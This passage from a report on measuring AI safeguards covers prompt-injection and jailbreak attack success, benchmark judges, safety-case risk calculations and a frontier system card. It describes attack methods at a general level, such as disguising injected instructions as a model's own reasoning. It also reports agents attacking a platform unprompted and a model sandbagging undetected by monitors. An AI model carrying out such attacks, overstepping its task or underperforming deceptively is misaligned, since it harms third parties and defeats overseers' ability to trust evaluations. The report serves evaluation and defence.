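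Most human attempts failed, and fewer than 1% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting worked. The competitors still beat every challenge, because many people were trying different ideas and only one had to work.

### How far automation has caught up

Automated tests that use few queries can already catch many of the errors that static sets miss. *AutoDojo* (2026) adds an adaptive attacker to AgentDojo's scenarios and gives it only a small number of queries. On GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, five of the ten defenses it covers had kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero, and the adaptive attacker got past four of those five. PIGuard had blocked every static attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time. The larger search by Nasr and colleagues had reached between 49% and 71% against PIGuard on other models, so the smaller search probably still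 understates the weakness.

These tests can also distinguish between defenses. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 automated attacks on nine setups that had to keep a secret. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each answer before delivery.

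OpenAI trained a language model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how it was trained against several defending models that improved at the same time, so it had to keep finding new attacks. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models, and few outside testers would have enough to repeat it.

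Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt injection competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Its average success rate was well above that of the human-written attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* made a different comparison, counting a scenario as a human success if anyone had solved it. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and images. Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't make it universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

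Human attacks lose their value as a test once they become a fixed collection. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every recorded attack from the same competition except one that the scoring software had wrongly counted as a success. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from the competition's platform succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They describe human red teaming as close to saturation, meaning it no longer finds much. But replaying old attacks on new models is a static test, and their own swarm still succeeded on 34 of 100 tasks against Gemini 4 Argon. A fair comparison would let skilled people attack the new models directly, with the same feedback as the program.

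Programs have also begun to do some of the inventing that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues thought in 2023 they could not do. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in the output of their search attack. GPT-Red, however, found a way to disguise an instruction as the target model's own reasoning, a method that another research group discovered independently at about the same time. In most of GPT-Red's training, though, OpenAI's software set the goal of each attack and the place where GPT-Red could insert it, whereas a human attacker can examine a whole system and decide where to start.

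## What do general benchmarks of harmful requests measure?

In AgentDojo's simulated office, software can check whether an agent carried out the attacker's task. Jailbreak testers rarely have such a check, because a jailbreak produces text and someone has to judge whether that text would help a person do harm. Researchers have built general benchmarks so that everyone can try the same requests and judge the replies the same way, but the resulting percentage is hard to interpret.

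### One run from start to finish

Suppose a tester collects 100 harmful requests, disguises each one with the same jailbreak and sends them to a model. An automatic judge, usually another language model, labels each reply harmful or harmless. If it labels 18 replies harmful, the tester reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 18%. Because the tester tried each request once, this is both the share of attempts and the share of requests counted as successful.

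The choice of requests may distort a benchmark's result. Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in 2023 with 520 requests, all written by a language model. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) count 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among them, so a model's handling of this one topic can move its score by almost five percentage points. Another early set includes a question about whether the user's symptoms mean cancer, with no symptoms listed, so no model could answer it. A third includes a question about edible marijuana that GPT-4 answers without any jailbreak, so a judge could record a successful attack when there was no refusal to overcome.

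The attack can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave plain requests and jailbroken versions of them to eight models whose weights anyone can download. Three of the larger models gave fewer harmful replies to the jailbroken versions than to the plain ones. The results don't show whether the models recognized the jailbreaks, the models failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge failed to understand replies written in a disguised form.

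Some replies are neither clear refusals nor clear compliance. A model may begin with a refusal and then supply the information anyway, or sound willing but stay vague. A tester who limits the length of replies may cut off the harmful part. The safety tests in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), for example, stopped each reply after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

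### From AdvBench to AILuminate

Zou and colleagues decided whether an attack had worked by searching the reply for set phrases. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench (2024) to compare automated attacks under the same conditions, and they replaced the phrase search with a language model trained to judge the replies. HarmBench has 400 text requests in seven categories, ranging from chemical and biological weapons to harassment and copyright violations, and 110 more requests that include images.

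Chao and colleagues designed JailbreakBench, also from 2024, so that other researchers could repeat a test. They fixed the requests and the threat models, and published the attack prompts. The benchmark has only 100 requests, 45 of which overlap with earlier collections.

Souly and colleagues developed StrongREJECT at the same time as HarmBench, so their criticisms apply mainly to AdvBench and other early sets. They chose 313 requests in six categories that all the major developers prohibit. They checked that the requests were distinct, that models at the time refused them, and that a person could verify the answers.

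AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a general safety benchmark that tests models on harmful requests without a jailbreak, across twelve categories of harm. MLCommons publishes about half of the prompts for practice and keeps the official test set private so that developers can't train on it. Maple and colleagues built their jailbreak benchmark by applying known types of attack to 264 of the practice prompts.

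| Benchmark | Requests | How replies are judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Search for set phrases | ASR |
| HarmBench | 400 text, 110 with images | Trained classifier, yes or no | ASR |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | Language model, safe or unsafe | ASR |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Language model, refusal and quality of answer | Average score from 0 to 1 |
| AILuminate | More than 24,000 per language | Several models together | Grades, overall and by category |

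Researchers use newer sets alongside the older ones. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still describes AdvBench and HarmBench as standard benchmarks, two years after Souly and colleagues listed AdvBench's faults. *Self-ReSET* (2026) and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) use both HarmBench and StrongREJECT in their experiments.

Good results on several of these sets provide less independent evidence than they seem to, because the sets overlap. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pools AdvBench, StrongREJECT and half of HarmBench. An automatic comparison removed 183 near-duplicates, which cut AdvBench from 520 requests to 360. In a separate test set, the same paper puts the 55 original JailbreakBench requests in the easy tier. The harder tiers come from two larger collections: AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, and WildJailbreak, from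 which the paper takes 2,000 disguised requests.

### What an automatic judge counts as success

Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with people. Five paid labelers rated 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully jailbroken, and the median rating was treated as the correct score. A search for refusal phrases scored the replies 0.484 too high on average, because it counts any reply that doesn't refuse as a success, even an incoherent one. Four judges that used language models also scored them too high, by 0.152 to 0.354. HarmBench's judge was only 0.013 too high, and the main version of StrongREJECT's was 0.012 too high.

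A lenient judge can also mislead researchers about which attacks work best. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the phrase search tended to rank jailbreaks in the opposite order from the labelers, with a rank correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.82 for HarmBench's judge. Souly and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published attack that only translated requests into a minority language and had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. Most of the replies they got lacked content or made no sense.

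StrongREJECT's judge gives a reply to each request a score of

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two values run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse but is only half specific (0.5) and not very convincing (0.25) scores 0.375. A judge that looks only for refusals would count it as a complete success.

MLCommons uses a different definition of harm. Its judge rates whether a reply treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and, separately, whether it gives usable help. For most categories, the top rating on either scale is enough for a violation. A reply that praises a crime but contains no useful information could count as a full violation for MLCommons but score low on StrongREJECT. Both definitions are reasonable, but they measure different things. Maple and colleagues name the lack of a standard definition as one reason they could not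 always reproduce published success rates.

They also tested their judge on 859 replies that people had labeled. It marked 16.4% of the harmful replies as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that marked 37.9% of all safe replies as harmful would report a rate of at least 37.9% even for models that never gave a harmful reply, and the reported rate under attack was 18.65%. The labeled replies were probably harder to judge than the full set, which must include many plain refusals. Other researchers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the score.

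Maple and colleagues argue that the judge is consistent enough to compare models, since the same judge scores all of them. They concede that its errors may differ between models and between types of attack, which would favour some models over others.

A judge can also miss the same harmful replies as the defense under test. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in which a developer uses the benchmark's own judge as an output filter. The filter blocks every reply the judge would call harmful, so the defense gets a perfect score by definition. Harmful replies that the judge misses still reach the user and count as safe. A filter trained on similar data could cause a milder version of this problem. Attackers may also fool the judge directly, which would make a strong attack look weak.

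Some papers still use the older method of counting refusals, even though better judges are available. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* reports results on HarmBench and JailbreakBench as the share of requests that the model refused. A language model counts the refusals, but a useful harmful answer and a useless one still score the same.

### When a jailbroken answer is wrong

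Even an expert may struggle to tell whether a jailbroken answer about weapons is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Llama 3.1, a Meta model, to refuse questions on school maths or biology, and then attacked them with eight kinds of jailbreak. They define the jailbreak tax as

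(accuracy of the original model − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy of the original model,

counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered.

The largest Llama 3.1 model in the main experiment originally answered 93.9% of the school maths questions correctly. An attack called PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request, cut its accuracy by about 91%, so fewer than one answer in ten was right. A measure that counts every non-refusal as a success would count all of those answers, including the wrong ones.

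Other jailbreaks, such as those that fill the prompt with examples of a compliant model, left accuracy largely intact, although in one test these attacks got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Across all the attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy. The reduction was not smaller for more capable models or larger for harder maths problems.

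An artificial ban on maths may not behave like real safety training, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, with its own safeguards. They reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, which made the model refuse most of them. Since strange wording alone can cause mistakes, they also reworded problems to mention harmless things like unicorns, for comparison. PAIR and a similar attack got answers more than 99% of the time, and the most damaging jailbreak reduced accuracy by 26%.

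Souly and colleagues had found a similar effect with Dolphin, a model with no safety training. The jailbreaks that most often got past other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. By contrast, Nikolić and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, whose designers saw little loss of ability with the only jailbreak they tried.

The tax is a reason to doubt high success rates, but it gives developers little protection. An attacker who gets poor answers from one jailbreak can switch to another with a lower tax. Switching is easiest when the attacker can check the answers, for example by running code, and much harder when the attacker lacks the expertise to recognize a mistake.

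### One percentage for insults and weapons

Most of these benchmarks give each request the same weight. Suppose a benchmark has 24 requests in each of ten categories. Model A writes all 24 insults it is asked for and refuses everything else, while Model B answers all 24 questions about weapons and refuses everything else. Each model fails on 24 of 240 requests, so both have an ASR of 10%. A developer worried about mass casualties would much rather release Model A, but the overall score doesn't distinguish between the two.

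Weighting harmful answers by severity could separate the two models, but people would disagree about how many insults are as bad as one weapons answer. Reporting each category separately avoids that disagreement, but each figure is then based on few requests. For example, Model A refused all 24 weapons questions. If those were a random sample, its true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as about 12%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

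The averages in Maple and colleagues' results hide large differences between categories. Across all categories, the share of harmful replies rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one. For weapons capable of mass harm it rose almost fivefold, from 3.65% to 17.85%, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. The 3.65% is seven of 192 replies from all eight models combined. A buyer choosing between Model A and Model B would need each model's results by category, but Maple and colleagues do not publish them because they can't yet state a reliable margin of error.

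Categories can also differ in whether a harmful reply counts as a failure. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing existing text. When such a model fails a copyright test, the result reflects a design choice rather than a weakness under attack. They suggest testing one type of harm at a time, starting with simple cases such as slurs, which software can detect without a language model as judge. They accept that narrow tests may leave out much of what real attackers do.

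Many of the requests would give a criminal little help even if the model answered them well. Souly and colleagues chose questions for StrongREJECT that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. This lets testers check and publish the replies without creating a new danger, but it also makes a high StrongREJECT score poor evidence of uplift. To measure uplift, testers need questions that are hard to answer without the model, and experts who can mark the replies.

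Uplift is the wrong measure for some harms, though. A message that encourages a user to hurt themselves is dangerous even if similar messages are easy to find online, and a harassing letter harms its recipient even if the user could have written it unaided. Maple and colleagues use this argument to support broad benchmarks, noting that FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard covers only weapons of mass harm and cyberattacks. A company that runs a public chatbot also has to worry about hate and self-harm.

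### Do the scores track general capability?

Developers could also improve a safety score simply by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting such gains as progress in safety. The researchers combined each of 26 chat models' results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score, then compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a higher score there may show only that a model knows more.

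Jailbreak scores did not follow this pattern. Ren and colleagues attacked the models with three kinds of jailbreak on HarmBench's requests and measured how often the attacks failed. The correlations between this failure rate and capability ranged from −28.4% to −42.8%, so more capable models tended to resist somewhat less well. Several of the researchers had also built HarmBench and had an interest in this result, but the negative correlations make safetywashing unlikely in jailbreak benchmarks of that period.

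A negative correlation raises a different problem, because a weak model can look safe when it fails to understand the attack. Maple and colleagues describe a threshold of ability for jailbreaks that encode or transform a request. A model below the threshold misreads the request and replies harmlessly, while the attack works on a model above it unless the developer's safety training covered that kind of disguise. Upgrading a model past this threshold may therefore raise its ASR even though its safeguards are no worse.

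Ren and colleagues also found that tests built from fixed difficult examples can turn into capability tests. Scores on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers find hard, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. Scores under a gradient attack with the usual limit of 8/255 had a correlation of −41.8%. ImageNet-A may once have measured something separate from ordinary accuracy, but as classifiers improved in general, they also improved on its photographs.

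### Open tests and hidden ones

General benchmarks are cheap enough to run often. Souly and colleagues could try a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests in about 15 minutes, for less than a dollar. A developer can repeat the run after every update and investigate any sudden jump in the score. Even a judge with a known bias can help here, as long as the judge stays the same. Schwinn and colleagues warn that a new version of a commercial judge can drastically change the results, and the developer might then mistake a change in the judge for a change in the model.

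StrongREJECT has 313 requests, so its average score is accurate to within about 0.05 at 90% confidence, which is enough to notice a large change. Souly and colleagues say the set is too small to be a definitive measure of a model's robustness, and recommend using larger tests alongside it.

Open benchmarks let outsiders check a claim, but developers can also train their models on the published requests or tune them to satisfy the published judge. Maple and colleagues therefore keep their attack prompts and the details of their judge private, and offer access to approved reviewers. So far, one of MLCommons's own member organizations has reviewed how they carried out the attacks.

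## How is a safeguard tested against a stated threat?

A developer worried about a particular harm can design a test around it instead of using a general list of harmful requests. The developer describes who might cause the harm and what the safeguards must prevent, then pays people to try to get past the safeguards. Vault doors are tested in much the same way, but their specification also states how long the door must hold. Language model developers have no such agreed figure, so they must also argue that their safeguards are strong enough.

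### Five steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models and their safeguards. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, divides an evaluation into five steps.

1. State the safeguard requirements. The developer turns a rule for users, such as a ban on cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards stop users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. It helps to name the attackers considered and any assumptions about them.
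2. Establish a safeguards plan. The developer lists the safeguards that keep attackers from using the system at all, those that stop an attacker who has access from getting harmful behavior, and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Document evidence of sufficiency. The evidence may come from red teaming, static attack sets or automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of it or check what the developer has gathered.
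4. Establish a plan for regular assessment. New jailbreaks appear after release, so a safeguard that was strong enough in March may not be in June.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the assessment plan are sufficient. The developer writes down why the safeguards meet the requirements, shows this to outsiders for criticism and, if possible, publishes a version without the sensitive details.

A developer who writes the requirement before seeing any results can't adjust it to fit them. But AISI lets the developer choose the requirement and sets no pass mark.

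The steps follow security engineering practice, but AISI also appeals to machine learning practice. In the abstract of *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, AISI argues that clear problem statements and evaluations have sped up progress in many parts of machine learning and should do the same for safeguards.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two ways a developer can argue that a model poses little danger of misuse. If the model can't help with the harm, the developer can show that and needs no special safeguards. If it can, the developer has to show that its safeguards keep attackers from getting that help. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of them at AISI, work through the safeguards argument for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety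 Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

The assumed attacker is a novice, one person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A misuse attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse, filters inputs and outputs, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and pays for reports of jailbreaks. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the filters on newly discovered jailbreaks.

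Experts on the threat write a set of requests that such an attacker would need answered. Red teamers then try to get answers from the protected model. Each answer receives a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. The result for each red teamer is a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. (How to interpret expert hours is a separate problem.)

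Account bans would interrupt red teaming, so the developer measures their effect separately. The system notifies red teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. Another team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

Clymer and colleagues try to make each step err on the side of caution. Red teamers may start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. Red teamers also learn their score after each submission, while a novice might spend weeks on a wrong answer before discovering the mistake. The developer pays red teamers for success, and they should not own shares in the company, since shareholders may prefer the model to pass.

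The developer then estimates the yearly harm, or risk R, as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. The developer calculates R once for a world without the model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference is the model's uplift, expressed as harm:

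U = R(protected model) − R(no model).

(In the published formula for the world without the model, p(t) is the curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

The red team's results enter through p(t). Suppose an attacker with an unprotected model makes Q requests a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. Then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

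In other words, r answers are worth the same to the attacker with or without safeguards, but they take longer to get.

The numbers in this example are invented. Experts expect ten attempts a year, and each success would cause $100 million of damage. Attackers make two requests a day to an unprotected model. The red team needed an extra half day per request to get past the safeguards, so the same work takes twice as long with the protected model. An attacker who spends 100 days with the protected model gets as far as one who spends 50 days with the unprotected model. An attacker who spends 25 days or less has no chance of success, even with the unprotected model.

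| Days before giving up | Share of attackers | Chance of success, no model | Chance, unprotected model | Chance, protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 30% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 200 | 20% | 2% | 10% | 4% |

Without the model, the average chance of success is 0.3 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.7%. Ten attempts at $100 million each put $1 billion at stake each year, so the expected harm is $7 million a year. The same calculation gives $37 million with the unprotected model and $11 million with the protected one. The safeguards therefore reduce the expected harm the model adds from $30 million to $4 million a year. If the developer's threshold is $5 million, the developer may release the model.

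The answer depends heavily on the experts' estimates. If they had expected 20 attempts a year instead of ten, the added harm would be $8 million and the model would fail, even with the same red-team results.

In Clymer and colleagues' method, only E(r) comes from the red team, and the developer has to extrapolate it beyond the hours tested. Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long attackers persist and how often attackers would succeed without the model. The experts also use tests of the unprotected model's capabilities to estimate its effect. The finished safety case lists much of its evidence as "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

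In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Schuett, Williams and colleagues argue that a developer should not decide whether to release a model by comparing a risk estimate with a risk threshold. They work at or with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organization. They recommend also using capability thresholds, which specify what a model can do and which protections it then needs. They support structured argument about safety, and want developers of the most capable models to write safety cases.

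### When the developer has to respond

Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps its red team working after release and gives it the same access to the internet and black markets that a novice would have. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

They chose one month arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. They define a universal jailbreak strictly here, as an automatic or trivially easy way to reword any question and get the same answer that unrestricted access would give. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices still needed time to finish an attempt. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic if the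 jailbreak becomes widely known.

This reasoning works only for harms that take a long time and many requests. If a jailbreak let someone cause great damage within days, a month would be too slow, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case unsolved.

### Does access to a model help a novice?

The calculation subtracts the harm expected without the model because a safeguard achieves little if it withholds something the attacker can easily find elsewhere. Developers often judge a model's dangerous abilities from written tests. Leading models already outperform experts on these tests in some areas of biology, but an attacker using the model also has to ask the right questions, recognize mistakes and carry out the work by hand.

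In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices perform dual-use biology, meaning skills with both beneficial and harmful applications, in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, finalized the statistical analysis before learning who was in which group, and had independent judges assess the results.

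In the trial, 5.2% of the novices with a model achieved the main outcome, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. This gives no sign that the models helped novices achieve it, despite the models' high scores on written tests.

But the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages correspond to four and five successes. A rough 95% range for the models' effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6. An increase of 6 points would nearly double the success rate, and therefore the expected harm in the formula above.

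The result also covers only mid-2025 models, and later ones may explain laboratory work better or need less skill from the user. It cannot show how much a model would help a trained scientist. It is good evidence against treating a benchmark score as a measure of uplift, but weak evidence about the danger of a model released in late 2026.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the threats the company considered and the tests it ran. OpenAI uses capability thresholds instead of estimating expected harm. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can help an expert develop a new, highly dangerous threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human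 intervention.

OpenAI placed Astra at the High level in biology as a precaution, partly based on four written tests. On one, a set of virology questions, Astra scored 55.8%, above a threshold of 31% based on experts' performance. It passed the thresholds on three of the four tests, but it passed one of those only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Otherwise, a model trained to refuse dangerous questions would look less knowledgeable than it is. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion, and the trial by Hong and colleagues shows why.

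Astra is OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out this level of ability. In response, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, but it still released the model.

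The cyber threat model covers both well-resourced attackers and smaller groups. Its scenarios include a program that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack on critical infrastructure, and a break-in to financial systems that costs billions of dollars. In biology, OpenAI worries most about someone who keeps asking for help over a long period, and less about one harmful answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored advice. Clymer and colleagues rely on a similar assumption.

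OpenAI first tested Astra alone, without the filters and monitoring used in deployment. On a static set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On severe biological requests, the figures were 98.2% and 10.3%. Attack programs had written these prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so the comparison probably exaggerates Astra's advantage. To limit the effect of training on similar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attack program it had not used to produce training data.

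OpenAI then attacked the model together with its safeguards. Its testers could read the safeguard policies and the model's written reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. Running Astra for one part of this work took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. The testers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), and OpenAI added protections against them.

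Four private red-teaming firms also attacked the protected system and could see which layer had blocked them. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock behavior that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the forbidden task. For cyberattacks, OpenAI checked whether the jailbroken model could still write working exploits for known flaws. This avoids counting useless answers as successes, a common problem with general jailbreak benchmarks.

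SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its own list of requests. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. SecureBio has noted that answers to requests on its refusal list vary in how dangerous they are. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the model's answers scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety on severe requests and 0.970 on dual-use ones. The gap between SecureBio's and OpenAI's results may come largely from different views of what a model should refuse.

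OpenAI says it wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak, but the public card gives no minimum.

### Missing attackers and private evidence

A test against a stated threat can't cover an attacker nobody thought to include. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. No malicious user had asked them to, so a threat model limited to misuse would have excluded them. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after the incident, and the Astra threat model includes unauthorized harmful actions by the model.

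Assumptions can also become outdated. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model's behavior in tests would match its behavior in use, partly because language models didn't seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to survive safety testing. When testers pushed Astra to underperform deliberately in OpenAI's 2026 tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms deliberately when unprompted, but a developer would now need new evidence to reuse the 2025 argument.

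Developers have good reason to keep some details of their safeguards private, because publishing them all could help attackers. OpenAI's card is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report. The company developed three detailed biological scenarios but showed them only to selected outsiders. It partly followed Kerckhoffs's principle by giving its testers more information than an ordinary attacker would have. But the public can't check whether the scenarios were the right ones or whether the evidence justified the decision.

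The developer also usually decides which attackers are likely, which jailbreaks are serious and whether the result is good enough. OpenAI's leadership judged Astra's safeguards sufficient after a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group. Outside red teamers can reduce this conflict of interest, but those who tested Astra still worked to OpenAI's criteria. By contrast, the federal agency that certifies vault doors doesn't manufacture them.

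Results from different companies are also hard to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. It recommends shared benchmarks for biological risk, with separate results for each type of risk and for harmless requests blocked by mistake. Companies would also report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they are bypassed. They would report these results for each major version of the service, since a company may offer the same model with weaker safeguards to approved researchers.

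Such benchmarks would test only part of the protection, because current evaluations mostly cover the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. The GovAI report therefore also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine evidence about all the layers and show which kinds of attacker the safeguards can withstand, just as a vault door's class shows which kinds of break-in it can withstand.

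## Should risk be read from the average attack or the worst one?

Clymer and colleagues' risk calculation requires an attacker's chance of success. Testers measure that chance in several ways and often call every result "attack success rate" (ASR), even though the same model can look safe by one measure and broken by another.

### Four quantities

Suppose a test has M harmful requests, and a single attempt at request i succeeds with probability pᵢ. Let S(a) be the share of requests on which jailbreak a succeeds.

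| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Success per attempt | (1/M) Σ pᵢ |
| Success per request within k attempts | (1/M) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] |
| Success of the best attack in a set | the largest S(a) in the set |
| Existence of a universal jailbreak | whether any attack the threat model allows has S(a) ≥ t |

The second formula assumes that attempts are independent. In the last one, t is the share of requests that the study treats as "most".

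The best single attack in a set is easy to confuse with the best attack for each request. Suppose one jailbreak works on requests 1 to 50 out of 100, and another works on requests 51 to 100. The best single jailbreak scores 50%, so neither is universal if the study sets t at 80%. But an attacker who can choose between them for each request gets all 100 answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that published papers use "Top-1" for both kinds of score.

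The best score in a set is also partly luck. If 100 unrelated jailbreaks each have a true success rate of 10% and a tester tries each one once on the same 100 requests, the highest score will probably be about 18%. The tester can remove this bias by retesting the top jailbreak on new requests.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure, counting a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability pᵢ, all k attempts succeed with probability pᵢᵏ, so a jailbreak that works 90% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only 35% of the time. This measure is appropriate when an attacker needs every step of a long task to work and can't repeat a failed step.

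### What one average hides

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 attempts, it is 99%.

Now suppose that half the requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each request break only 43% of them. The table compares three imaginary models with the same average.

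| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 1% on every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99% |
| Model B: 2% on half the requests, 0% on the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| Model C: 100% on one request in 100, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per request would give all three models an ASR of 1%. A developer couldn't learn from that number how much a patient attacker could get, or what to repair. Model C's developer can work on the few requests that always get through, while Model A has a small weakness across all requests. Reporting the success rate after several different numbers of attempts would distinguish the three models.

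Real attempts are rarely independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer than the formula predicts. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the 10-attempt column applies.

Real models are also easier to jailbreak on some requests than on others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by a constant factor with each new attempt. Averaged over all requests, this chance usually shrinks much more slowly, because attempts on some requests have a tiny chance of success. Llama 3 8B was an exception. The attackers jailbroke it on every request within their budget, so it had no such resistant requests.

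A tester can use this pattern to predict the result of a long attack from a short one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make n attempts at each request and fit a curve to the spread of success rates. They then estimate success within a larger number of attempts, N, as

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^α,

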